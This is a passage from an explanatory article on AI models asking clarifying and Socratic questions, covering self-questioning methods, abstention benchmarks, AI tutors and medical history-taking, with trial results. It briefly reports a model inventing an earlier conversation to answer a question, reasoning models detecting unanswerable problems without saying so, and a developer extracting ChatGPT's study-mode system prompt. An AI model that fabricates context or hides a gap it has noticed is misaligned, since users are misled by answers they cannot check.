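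| 8 | Make a hint | The director of *Jaws* was born on 18 December 1946. |
| 9 | Answer the question about the 1940s | Chamberlain to May 1940, Churchill to July 1945, then Attlee, high confidence |
| 10 | Make a hint | Attlee was prime minister from July 1945 until after the 1940s. |
| 11 | Answer the main question again | Attlee, high confidence |

The model has used eleven calls to confirm its first answer. If it had been highly confident at the start, it would have stopped after one call, whether or not the answer was right. Xu and colleagues list this early stopping as a weakness, because ChatGPT was often overconfident and so seldom wrote sub-questions.

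Their 2023 results with ChatGPT, in percentages correct, were still better than those of the other methods they tried.

| Method | Competition maths | Physics | Chemistry | Logic | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 7.0 | 65.1 | 53.2 | 54.7 | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 7.3 | 67.7 | 57.1 | 48.3 | 1 |
| Most common answer from 20 chains | 7.0 | 68.5 | 59.3 | 49.0 | 20 |
| Recursive questioning, two turns | 7.7 | 71.5 | 63.5 | 59.3 | 9.2 |
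| Recursive questioning, three turns | 11.7 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 58.0 | 18.7 |

The tests were small, and in physics the method answered only seven more of the 235 questions correctly than the next-best method. But with GPT-4, it also beat chain of thought by about five points in both chemistry and logic.

More self-questioning could also make an answer worse. In one physics example, ChatGPT had to say on what sort of day sound travels slightly faster. By its second turn, it had correctly chosen a hot day, but with only medium confidence. Given a third turn, it gathered hints about humidity and density and switched to "None of these".

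### Testing an answer from both sides

A model can also question a claim that it is inclined to accept. GPT-3 called the statement "One is a number that comes before zero" true, and did the same when "before" became "after". Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, tried to get reliable answers out of a model this inconsistent. The name comes from the Greek for midwifery, Socrates' image for drawing out what a person already knows. The method has four steps:

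1. The model gives a reason why the statement is true and a reason why it is false.
2. For each reason, the model judges both the reason and its negation. The reason passes if the model calls one true and the other false.
3. If a reason fails, the model treats it as a new statement and returns to step 1. After two levels, the method drops any branch that has not reached a reason that passes.
4. A separate program, called a MAX-SAT solver, chooses the set of true and false labels that agrees best with everything the model has said.

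The solver needs two kinds of weight. The first measures how firmly the model believes a reason *E*:

$$w_E = \frac{p(\text{true}\mid E) - p(\text{true}\mid \text{not } E)}{p(\text{true}\mid E) + p(\text{true}\mid \text{not } E)}$$

The second weight measures how well a reason fits the side it is supposed to support. It is the probability that the model writes the reason for that side, divided by the sum of the probabilities that it writes the reason for each side. A weight of 0.5 means the reason suits both sides equally.

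One of Jung and colleagues' examples is the claim that Captain Kirk is part of *Star Wars*. The reason against is that Kirk is a character in *Star Trek*. Suppose that the reason in favour is that Kirk commands a spaceship, and that the weights are as follows:

| Reason | Belief | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Against: Kirk is a character in *Star Trek* | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| In favour: Kirk commands a spaceship | 0.7 | 0.55 |

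Labeling the claim false lets the solver keep both beliefs and the link from *Star Trek* to "false", for a total of 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.4. The best total with the claim labeled true is 2.15, which requires dropping the belief that Kirk is in *Star Trek*. The solver therefore labels the claim false.

With GPT-3, the method scored 72.5% on Com2Sense, a set of true-or-false commonsense questions, compared with 58.1% for a plain prompt and 61.4% for a vote among several explanations. On CREAK, which tests factual claims, it scored 85.2%, ten points above the best rival prompt. In these experiments a small second model judged how the reasons were related, so self-questioning produced only part of these results. The method also works only for true-or-false questions and needs the model's probabilities, which many chat services don't provide.

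Chang (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models With the Socratic Method*, offers templates that need only text. In one, which evaluates an article, GPT-3 first finds the article's conclusion, using a note on where conclusions usually appear, then lists the reasons for it. For each reason, it identifies the evidence and rates the strength of the argument and the credibility of the source from 1 to 10. If the evidence is a claim from another document, GPT-3 applies the template to that document too. Finally, it looks for counterarguments and rates them as well.

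The same techniques can help an assistant examine a request. The last column applies them to an order for "200 A4 leaflets".

| Technique | Purpose | Question for the assistant to ask itself |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Settle what a term means | Is an "A4 leaflet" a flat page or an A4 sheet folded smaller? |
| Cross-examination | Test the evidence for a belief | What in the order points to a flat page? |
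| Dialectic | Look for the opposing case | What points to a folded sheet? |
| Hypothesis elimination | Rule out ideas that conflict with the evidence | Does the customer's artwork have fold marks? |
| Counterfactual reasoning | Imagine that things were different | If the customer wanted it folded, would the price change? |

Chang recommends counterfactuals mainly for imaginative writing, but here they serve as the value-of-information test. Chang demonstrates the techniques through examples, so the templates are more useful for their wording than as evidence that the techniques improve accuracy.

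### Models that already reason

Many models released since late 2024 write out long reasoning before they answer, often with sub-questions and second thoughts that nobody requested. A Self-Ask prompt has less to add to a model like that. A more recent method, Socratic Self-Refine, instead checks the reasoning after the model has finished. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SSR*, describe the steps:

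1. The model solves the problem.
2. It splits its solution into sub-questions and sub-answers.
3. It answers each sub-question again several times, given only the problem and the earlier steps.
4. It compares the new answers with the original one. The less they agree with it, the lower the confidence in that step.
5. It replaces the weakest sub-answer with the most common new one and rewrites the solution to fit.

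The process then repeats. It is expensive, because checking a six-step solution five times takes 30 calls before the model rewrites anything.

In one of Shi and colleagues' illustrations, *x* + *y* = 13 and *xy* = 24, and the model has to find the distance from the point (*x*, *y*) to the origin. It tries to factorise *x*² − 13*x* + 24 and gets it wrong. Repeated attempts give (*x* − 4)(*x* − 6), (*x* − 8)(*x* − 3) and (*x* − 2)(*x* − 12), which are also wrong because the expression has no whole-number factors. The disagreement among them shows that the step is faulty, but a vote could not fix it. A better plan is to skip factorising and calculate *x*² + *y*² = 13² − 2 × 24 = 121, which gives a distance of 11. One version of the method therefore has the model review its overall plan first.

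The table compares the percentage of correct answers from that version, from a single attempt, and from Self-Refine, an earlier method in which the model criticises its whole answer and revises it.

| Model and task | Single attempt | Self-Refine | Socratic Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, hardest MATH problems | 74.9 | 68.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, AIME 2025 | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.3 |
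| GPT-5-mini, AIME 2025 | 37.0 | 53.7 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, small sudokus | 42.4 | 63.6 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, Humanity's Last Exam maths | 16.2 | 18.6 | 21.5 |
| GPT-5, Humanity's Last Exam maths | 28.0 | 26.6 | 29.6 |

GPT-5-mini improved a lot on sudokus and on the AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians, but it ran at its low reasoning setting, so it had plenty of room to improve. GPT-5, at a medium setting, answered only 15 more questions correctly out of 915. A developer with a newer model should probably try a higher reasoning setting before building anything this elaborate.

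### Whether self-criticism corrects errors

The Self-Refine column is relevant to an older dispute about whether language models can correct their own reasoning. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues argued that they could not yet do so without outside feedback. Some earlier successes had depended on an "oracle" that signaled when the model's answer was wrong. Without one, a model also reviews its correct answers and may change them to wrong ones.

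If *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, *f* the share of wrong answers that the review fixes and *b* the share of right answers that it breaks, then reviewing raises accuracy only when

$$(1-a)\,f > a\,b$$

For self-criticism to raise the accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time, the model has to correct wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones. At 95% accuracy, it has to do so at more than nineteen times the rate. Self-criticism can therefore become harder to benefit from as a model improves, unless the model also gets better at judging its answers.

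Later results are mixed. *Towards Reasoning Era* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, agrees that self-refinement fails without an oracle. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), models reviewed several of their own drafts. This brought their answers closer to the reference answers on TruthfulQA but may have made them worse on HotpotQA, whose questions take several steps. The models mostly picked the conclusion that the majority of their drafts had reached, rather than criticizing the drafts.

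GPT-5-mini gained 17 points on the AIME from Self-Refine, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that models cannot correct themselves. Developers can also train models to do this. *S²R* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach three models to check and correct their work, and improved their results across seven maths benchmarks. *ThinkTwice* (2026) trains a model to revise its own solutions without any hint about whether they are right. So the 2023 conclusion was probably right about the models tested then, but it is too broad for later ones. The GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5 results still give developers good reason to measure the effect of a review step before adding one.

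Where possible, an outside check, such as running a program or checking a sudoku solution against the rules, is better than having the model question itself. Checking what a customer meant by "leaflet" means asking the customer.

### Facts that only the user has

When only the user has the answer, a model that keeps questioning itself may make one up. For example, in *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) cut a school maths problem down to its last sentence, "How many bolts in total does it take?", and gave it to s1.1 32B, an open-weight reasoning model.

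The original problem was about bolts of fibre for a robe, and the answer was three. The model began well by noting that it needed more context and asking itself whether the user had mentioned a project earlier. It then answered its own question with "maybe this is related to the bridge we were discussing earlier", although there had been no earlier discussion. It also made up that the bridge was the Golden Gate and that someone had spoken of millions of bolts, and gave a final answer of 1,000,000.

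The same model was more careful with a question about how fast the top of a ladder slides down a wall. It noted several times that the ladder's length was missing and raised the possibility that the user had forgotten to include it. That would have been a good clarifying question, but the model instead tried one length after another, looked for a match among the multiple-choice options, and picked one.

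### Whether more reasoning makes a model admit what is missing

Kirichenko and colleagues used AbstentionBench to test how often this happens. It contains more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer, drawn from 20 datasets. Some lack a detail, while others rest on a false premise or concern something nobody knows. A model passes by *abstaining*, which can mean saying it doesn't know, pointing out the problem or asking for clarification. The abstention rate therefore includes responses that don't ask the user anything.

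In one comparison, two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary chat models from which developers had made them. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers more accurate but did not make it abstain more, and on one set of maths problems it abstained less. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The written reasoning often contained doubts missing from the final answer.

Most later tests had similar results. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which asks models about their physical surroundings, reasoning helped the smallest models slightly and made the larger ones worse. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that turning on reasoning in Qwen models made them a little less likely to abstain on medical questions.

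*DeclineCraft* (2026) provides the cleanest comparison, running 13 models on the same questions with reasoning switched on and off. When the models had no documents to consult, reasoning lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 percentage points and raised accuracy on answerable questions by about one point. With retrieved documents, reasoning raised correct abstention by an average of 11.6 points in six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same amount in the other seven models. Because the effect varies, a developer has to test the particular model with and without documents.

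*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with people. The models correctly abstained less often than people did, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. They usually identified the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning anyway. People spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. However, people had an advantage because the experiment made them decide whether each question was answerable before they could write anything else.

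Models also do better when they first decide whether they have enough information to answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that tells the model to check whether it has everything it needs, say so if it doesn't, and otherwise answer briefly. The figures are percentages.

| Model and prompt | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Correct on complete questions |
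|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, no instruction | 52.9 | 21.1 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, check first | 72.8 | 65.8 | 94.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, no instruction | 45.3 | 18.6 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, check first | 56.5 | 52.7 | 89.1 |

Without the instruction, both models detected far more gaps than they reported, much as Su and Cardie's models detected ambiguity without asking about it. With the instruction, Qwen abstained on 66% of incomplete questions but only about 1% of complete ones. The instruction therefore made Qwen better at telling the two apart, which the prompts in the previous section seldom did. A missing number in a maths problem may be easier to detect than a second meaning in a customer's message.

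The instruction also lowered each model's score on complete questions by about three points. Its requirement to use as few words as possible may be part of the reason, so a developer could try the check without it.

Several studies suggest that models can detect an unanswerable question but fail to act on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but don't report this in their answers. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) used only ten training steps to change when a reasoning model abstains, while the model's ability to detect a missing premise stayed the same.

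### Sorting questions by who can answer them

The bolts example went wrong when the model answered a question that belonged to the user. A combined procedure makes it decide who can answer each question before it answers any of them:

1. **List the open questions.** Before starting the task, the model writes down what a good result depends on and what it doesn't yet know.
2. **Mark who can answer each one.** The choices are the model, the records, the user and nobody.
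3. **Answer the first two kinds.** The model works out what it can and looks up the rest. For anything it takes from the conversation or a file, it copies the exact words that contain the fact.
4. **Cut the user's list.** The model removes any question whose answer would not change the result. If a wrong guess would be easy to correct, it makes an assumption and says so.
5. **Ask what is left.** If one reply could change the next question, the model asks them one at a time.
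6. **Check the list again.** A reply may settle several questions or raise a new one.

Suppose a restaurant writes to the print shop, "Please reprint our menu for Saturday, same as last time but with the new prices." The assistant's list might look like this:

| Open question | Who can answer | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| What size, card and quantity did they have last time? | The records | Finds 60 laminated A4 menus |
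| How many large sheets will that take? | The model | Calculates it |
| What are the new prices? | The customer | Asks |
| Do they need the menus on Friday night or Saturday morning? | The customer | Doesn't ask, because the job will be ready on Thursday |
| How many menus will they use before prices change again? | Nobody | Repeats the last quantity and says so |

The customer sees only the final reply: "I can have 60 laminated A4 menus ready on Thursday, the same as last time. What are the new prices?"

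Marking is the step most likely to fail. A model that makes up an earlier conversation about a bridge will mark the project as something it can look up. Having the model copy the exact words guards against this, because an ordinary program can search the conversation for them and move the question to the user's list if they aren't there.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure. Gu and colleagues' prompt is the nearest thing to a test of its first two steps, and it only had to separate complete problems from incomplete ones. A developer can start with an instruction like this one for the print shop, also untested:

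> Before you start an order, list what you still need to know. Mark each item WORK OUT, LOOK UP, CUSTOMER or UNKNOWN. For each LOOK UP item, copy the words where you found the answer. If you can't find any, change the mark to CUSTOMER. Answer a CUSTOMER item yourself only if a wrong guess would be easy to correct, and say what you assumed. Ask about the other CUSTOMER items only if the answer would change the job.

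The list is extra work when a request has nothing missing. The assistant can skip it when a customer asks what time the shop closes, and use it for orders where a wrong guess would mean printing the job twice.

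## Asking about a person's starting point in tutoring and medicine

In tutoring and medicine, a model needs to ask about a person's starting point even when the request is clear. A restaurant owner reprinting menus can give the new prices when the print shop asks, but pupils who get a sum wrong often can't say what they have misunderstood, and patients may leave out an important symptom because they don't know it is important.

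"How do I do question 4?" has only one meaning, but a pupil who has never worked with percentages needs a different reply from one who made a mistake on the last line. "What can I take for a headache?" is just as clear, but the safe reply depends partly on what the person has already been taking. Telling people to include relevant background doesn't solve this, because they also need help working out what is relevant.

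### How a Socratic tutor prompt works

A typical prompt for a Socratic tutor instructs the model to find out what the learner understands, ask one question at a time and hold back the answer. *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026) reports that without such instructions, models on school platforms tend to give a complete answer straight away. It treats this as a habit rather than a lack of ability, and argues that making models larger will not fix it.

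Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, published the full prompt for a tutor they built with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. It teaches adults to write equations about fences. Learners must sketch the problem and write an equation before the tutor joins in, so their first attempt takes the place of an opening baseline question. An ordinary program checks the equation and chooses the model's instructions:

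- If the equation is wrong, the model guides the learner with short questions and does not give the answer.
- If it is still wrong after six replies, the model gives the answer and explains it step by step.
- If it is right, the model says why and stops, without another question.

The prompt also contains the correct equation and an explanation of it, so the model doesn't have to solve the problem while teaching it.

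In one session, the task was to fence a rectangle with 500 feet of fencing, leaving a 10-foot gap for a gate. The learner wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500, either of two problems could have caused this: not knowing how to find a perimeter or misunderstanding the gate. The tutor asked for the perimeter without a gate, and the learner wrote 2*x* + 2*y*, which was correct. The tutor then asked how the gate changed things, and the learner explained that they had removed a whole side. The tutor would have missed this mistake by explaining perimeters instead.

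### An opening exchange with a pupil

Suppose a pupil has to find the original price of a jumper that costs £40 after a 20% discount, and writes only "I don't get this". A tutor might begin like this:

| Tutor's question | Pupil's reply | What the reply rules in or out |
|---|---|---|
| What have you tried so far? | I added 20% and got £48. | The pupil can calculate a percentage and knows the old price was higher, so getting started isn't the problem. |
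| If the jumper had cost £48, what would it cost after 20% off? | £38.40. So 48 is wrong? | The pupil can apply a discount and check an answer, but can't yet work backwards. A reply of £28 would have suggested a more basic mistake, treating 20% as £20. |
| After 20% off, what percentage of the old price is left? | 80% | The pupil has what they need to see that £40 is 80% of the old price. A pupil who couldn't answer would need an explanation. |

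None of the questions contains the answer, £50. The last one comes closest to giving away the method, so the tutor should ask it only once they know the pupil can do the earlier steps. "Do you understand percentages?" would be a poor opening question, because a pupil who misunderstands percentages may well say yes.

A developer could start with a prompt like this one, which is untested:

> Ask the pupil to show you what they have tried. Ask one short question at a time until you find the first step they can't do. Don't give the answer or include it in a question. If they get stuck twice on the same step, stop asking and explain the step with different numbers, then let them try again. When they get the answer right, say why it is right and move on.

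### How Socratic tutoring goes wrong

The most obvious failure is that the model gives the answer away. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), one instructor changed a prompt several times, but the model kept answering the discussion questions. Chalkbeat reports that many pupils using Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education charity Khan Academy, sent off-topic messages or tried to persuade it to give them the answer.

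Leaving the answer out of the prompt would make the model less likely to leak it, but the model might then work it out incorrectly and lead the pupil towards a mistake. Asher and colleagues kept the answer in the prompt and had a program decide when the model could reveal it. The model therefore doesn't decide whether a pupil has tried long enough, though it could still reveal the answer too early.

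A tutor can also give away the idea in a leading question. In the session about the gate, the tutor finally asked how the learner would write the side "if we only subtract the 10-foot opening". The learner got the equation right, but the tutor had already supplied the subtraction. When *Beyond Direct Answering* scores a tutor, it checks whether a simulated child can state the concept without the tutor using the key word first. A developer can similarly check a sample of conversations for questions the pupil could have answered correctly just by agreeing.

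Questions are of little use to someone who lacks the basics. A pupil who doesn't know what a percentage is can't work out how to reverse one, and smaller questions about it just give them more they can't answer. In a study by Asher and colleagues, learners with lower starting scores reported the largest drop in how draining the session felt, even though the team had worried that the tutor would frustrate them. However, most of these learners were capable of the task. Asher and colleagues still expect questioning to fail with people much further behind, who may need teaching first.

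Starting too low can also be a problem. *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026) compared ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. When given a Socratic prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash began with very basic concepts, which would suit a beginner but waste the time of a pupil stuck on the last step.

Some AI tutors also keep asking questions for too long. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025), human tutors checked every message from LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, before a pupil saw it. They changed about a quarter of the messages, and in 44% of those cases they were adjusting the pace to avoid frustrating the pupil. One tutor described children who had the right answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM was still asking how they had reached it.

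### Study modes in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all now offer a learning mode that works roughly like a Socratic prompt. Anthropic introduced Learning Mode for Claude in April 2025, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's Study Mode will guide students to an answer stey by step*. OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes Google's Guided Learning for Gemini as explaining ideas gradually and checking understanding with short prompts.

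At launch, study mode was just a system prompt, which Willison (2025), a software developer, got ChatGPT to print. The prompt tells the model to ask for the user's goals or school year before starting, if it doesn't know them, but to "keep this lightweight". If the user doesn't say, the model should aim its explanations at a 10th grader, who is about 15 or 16. The model should also build on what the user already knows, check after difficult parts that they can restate the idea, and never do their homework for them.

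Asking for a pupil's school year is a quick way to choose vocabulary, but it reveals little about what the pupil can do. Two pupils in the same class may be stuck on the jumper problem for different reasons. Setting a short problem or asking to see their working would usually reveal more.

OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) says that relying on a prompt causes some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes, and that the company plans to train study mode's behaviour into its main models later. *TeachLM* (2025) informally assessed study mode with GPT-5, Learning Mode with Claude Sonnet 4 and Guided Learning with Gemini 2.5 Pro, without scoring them. All three often missed the learner's context, gave away answers, handled confusion badly and fell back on multiple-choice questions. These findings agree with OpenAI's own account of the weaknesses, but the paper promotes further training as the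 alternative, and newer models have since replaced all three.

A study mode also depends on the pupil wanting to use it. Users can turn off ChatGPT's study mode mid-conversation and get the answer they wanted (Axios, *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers*, 2025).

### What trials of AI tutors have found

To find out whether questioning helps people learn, a trial has to compare tutors that differ only in whether they ask questions, then test the learners without help. No trial has done exactly this, though some come closer than others.

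The best-known trial, by Bastani and colleagues (2025), took place in a Turkish high school. According to Knowledge at Wharton, nearly 1,000 pupils practised maths in three groups. One used GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT with GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third used only traditional resources such as the textbook.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than those without a chatbot but scored 17% lower on a later test. Pupils with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems but did about as well on the test as pupils without a chatbot. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most pupils using GPT Base just asked for the answer, which was correct only 51% of the time.

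GPT Tutor therefore avoided the harm but did not improve learning. It also had the teachers' material, so the trial can't show how much of the difference between the two chatbots came from withholding answers. The trial does show that pupils' success on practice problems with the tutor's help is a poor measure of what they have learned.

Asher and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of questioning. In their November 2026 trial, 400 adults who couldn't yet write the equations worked through three practice problems. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct answer, a second also got a standard explanation, and a third got an added explanation of their own mistake from Gemini 3.5 Flash. A fourth group talked to the Socratic tutor described above. Everyone then took a test without help.

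| Feedback | Average practice time | Harder versions of the practice problems | Problem combining several skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 6.8 minutes | 41% | 46% |
| Standard explanation | 6.8 minutes | 48% | 41% |
| Personal explanation | 7.3 minutes | 42% | 36% |
| Socratic tutor | 13.3 minutes | 54% | 42% |

The tutor led people to a correct answer after 64% of their mistakes. On harder versions of the practice problems, the people it taught scored 9 percentage points higher than the average of the two groups that got explanations, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. The tutor made no clear difference on the problem that combined several skills. The people it taught also found the session less frustrating and less demanding, despite spending nearly twice as long on it. Asher and colleagues had predicted that the tutor would not improve learning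 and that people would find the session more demanding.

The tutor's advantage may not have come from its questions, since it also let people try again, encouraged them and kept them practising for longer. Asher and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving the other groups extra problems to fill the same time. The test also came straight after the lesson, so it can't show whether the benefit lasted.

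The LearnLM trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools in 2025. When a pupil got the first question of a maths unit wrong, they received a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM under human supervision. On a second attempt at the same question, 65% of pupils with a hint succeeded, compared with 91% with a human tutor and 93% with LearnLM. On the first question of the next topic, the success rates were 56%, 61% and 66%.

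Chatting clearly helped more than a hint in the short term. But LearnLM's lead over human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, and it could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 point behind to 12 points ahead. Both kinds of tutor could ask questions, so that comparison tests whether it matters who wrote the messages, not whether asking helps. It also provides little evidence of what LearnLM would do alone, because the human tutors corrected its pacing before pupils could get frustrated.

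*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 6,000 middle-school pupils who used the same practice software with or without AI help. Pupils with AI help were more likely to get their next attempt right after a mistake, but they progressed more slowly and attempted fewer questions. A week later, the most encouraging results came from pupils who had AI help and also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, but their improvement was only marginally significant and mostly on material they had practised. The trial separates the effect of AI help from that of the rest of the software, but it doesn't separate the effect of the AI's questions from that of its other help.

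### Trials of whole products

Larger trials have tested complete products or teaching programmes, in which questioning is only one part. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo over two school years, and OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial of study mode. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI tutors on practice for the GRE, an exam for entry to graduate school. Li, Bray and colleagues let university instructors design their own AI tools.

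The table gives some results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are. An improvement of 0.3 SD would move an average student to about the 62nd percentile.

| Trial | Students | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oreopoulos and Low | Remedial maths pupils at 18 US middle schools | Usual remedial lessons, many using other software | 0.06 to 0.08 SD higher per year |
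| OpenAI | More than 300 college students | Google Search and YouTube, without AI summaries | About 15% higher in microeconomics, no clear difference in neuroscience |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 2,383 students, for one hour | Unrelated videos | Improved by 6 percentage points more |
| Li, Bray and colleagues | 7,200 students at 19 universities | Classes that had not yet introduced AI tools | 0.32 SD higher |

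The Khanmigo trial illustrates how much a tutor depends on the pupil. Oreopoulos and Low found that almost every pupil tried it, but the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but this had no detectable effect on how often pupils wrote to it. The overall improvement was about what would be expected from Khan Academy's exercises without AI.

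OpenAI's trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't separate the effect of guiding questions from that of having a chatbot at all. The university trial included 19 classes with coaching tools that used Socratic questioning, but also practice exams, simulations and course guides. Li, Bray and colleagues say they had too few classes to tell which tools worked.

Students improved about as much with the StudentBench AI tutors as with human tutors, with a difference of less than one percentage point. But the experimenters gave every tutor, human or AI, the student's mistakes on a 27-question test taken beforehand, so the tutors didn't have to ask questions to find the student's starting point. Where a recent test is available, a developer can also give the tutor the student's mistakes, so that it can use its questions to find out why the student made them.

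### An opening exchange with a patient

People asking medical questions may not realize that an ordinary habit is relevant. Someone who asks what to take for a headache might not think to mention that they take painkillers nearly every day, which can itself cause headaches. A few questions could bring this out and change the reply. This example is only an illustration, and doctors should write and check the questions for a real service.

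| Question | Reply | What the reply rules in or out |
|---|---|---|
| Did it come on suddenly, or do you have a fever with a stiff neck, confusion, weakness, or trouble speaking or seeing? | No, it built up over the afternoon. | A bleed in the brain, a stroke or meningitis is less likely. A yes would mean stopping the questions and sending the person for emergency care. |
| How often do you get headaches like this? | Most days since the spring. | This isn't an isolated headache, so the person should see a doctor whatever the cause. |
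| On how many days a month do you take something for them? | Nearly every day. | The painkillers may be keeping the headaches going, so suggesting another would be bad advice. |
| Which ones do you take? | Paracetamol, and ibuprofen on bad days. | Codeine is probably not involved. People who use it often may need to reduce it gradually. |

The model can now explain that taking painkillers often may be part of the problem and suggest talking to a doctor or pharmacist about stopping. If it had answered immediately, it would probably have recommended paracetamol or ibuprofen.

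The first question combines several warning signs because they all lead to the same action, and asking about them separately would delay it. The later questions are separate because each depends on the reply before it. In the medical part of MT-InfoSeek, Huang and colleagues found that models were less accurate when they asked the right questions in the wrong order.

### Whether asking improves a diagnosis

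*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), an early test, found that telling models to ask questions could make their diagnoses worse. It turned multiple-choice medical exam questions into conversations. The model started with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. At each turn it could ask a question or choose an answer, while another model played the patient, using facts from the full record.

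The models never asked questions unless the prompt gave them the option. Even then, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3 answered most cases without asking one. With the option to ask, their accuracy was on average 11.3% lower than when they had to answer from the same starting information. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 on one of the two sets of cases.

| What GPT-3.5 could do | Correct answers |
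|---|---|
| Answer from the starting information | 45.6% |
| Ask or answer, as it chose | 42.2% |
| Ask or answer, after rating its confidence | 50.2% |
| Answer from the full patient record | 55.8% |

The model often repeated questions or asked about things that weren't in the record, and the clutter seems to have confused it. Removing repeated questions and rewriting the conversation as a paragraph raised accuracy by 5.7 points, making the model more accurate than when it asked no questions. Some of the trouble therefore came from how the model used the replies rather than from asking questions.

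Having the model rate its confidence helped more. Before each turn, the best version chose from five levels, such as "somewhat confident", and explained its choice. It did this three times, averaged the ratings and asked a question if the average fell below a cut-off. The explanations improved the questions more than the decision about when to ask, much as reasoning did in the earlier prompting experiments. Li, Balachandran and colleagues tried several cut-offs and reported the best, so a cut-off chosen in advance would probably help slightly less.

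These models are now outdated, and the simulated patients were unusually cooperative, never forgetting a symptom or misunderstanding a question. The result is still a useful warning that a model allowed to ask questions may still be unable to take a medical history well.

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, covers a wider range of health conversations. Doctors wrote the marking criteria for each of its 5,000 conversations. One of its seven themes is context seeking, in which a good reply asks for missing details that would change the advice. In OpenAI's first results, models generally did worse at this than at telling people when to seek emergency care. The best model, o3, scored 60% across all themes, and GPT-4o scored 32%.

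In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 46% on a set of especially hard HealthBench conversations, up from o3's 32%. But the total score covers all the themes, so it can rise without the model asking better questions. HealthBench also grades a single reply, so a model can earn credit for a good question without having to use the answer. In MediQ, GPT-3.5 had trouble using the answers it received.

Google's AMIE is a research system for medical conversations. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, actors with 159 scripted cases consulted AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors by text chat, without knowing which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures.

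AMIE seems to have collected about as much useful information as the doctors and interpreted it better, since it did about as well when researchers had it diagnose from the doctors' conversations as it had from its own. The doctors were also at a disadvantage because most of them do not normally see patients by text chat. Even so, AMIE gathered information far better than MediQ's models did, which suggests that a system built for the purpose can take a good history from a cooperative patient.

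### What happens with members of the public

Ordinary people using chatbots have done much worse. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten. Each person had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally turn to.

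When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than people using their normal sources. The models alone correctly chose what to do in 56.3% of cases, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them.

Nature Asia (2026) reports that Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information. The models also sometimes gave misleading or wrong information. In one case, two people described similar symptoms of a bleed in the brain, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency help.

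Baseline questions could reduce the problem of missing information, but this trial did not test whether they would. Some participants also failed to act on correct suggestions, and more questions wouldn't change that. A better experiment would give people the same model with and without an instruction to take a history, then compare their decisions.

Bean and colleagues also concluded from the trial that neither tests with simulated patients nor medical exams predicted how the models would perform with people. A good score on MediQ, which simulates patients, is therefore a poor reason to use a model with real ones. AMIE was tested with human actors, but they had rehearsed their cases and had no reason to be frightened, distracted or embarrassed.

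### When questions must wait

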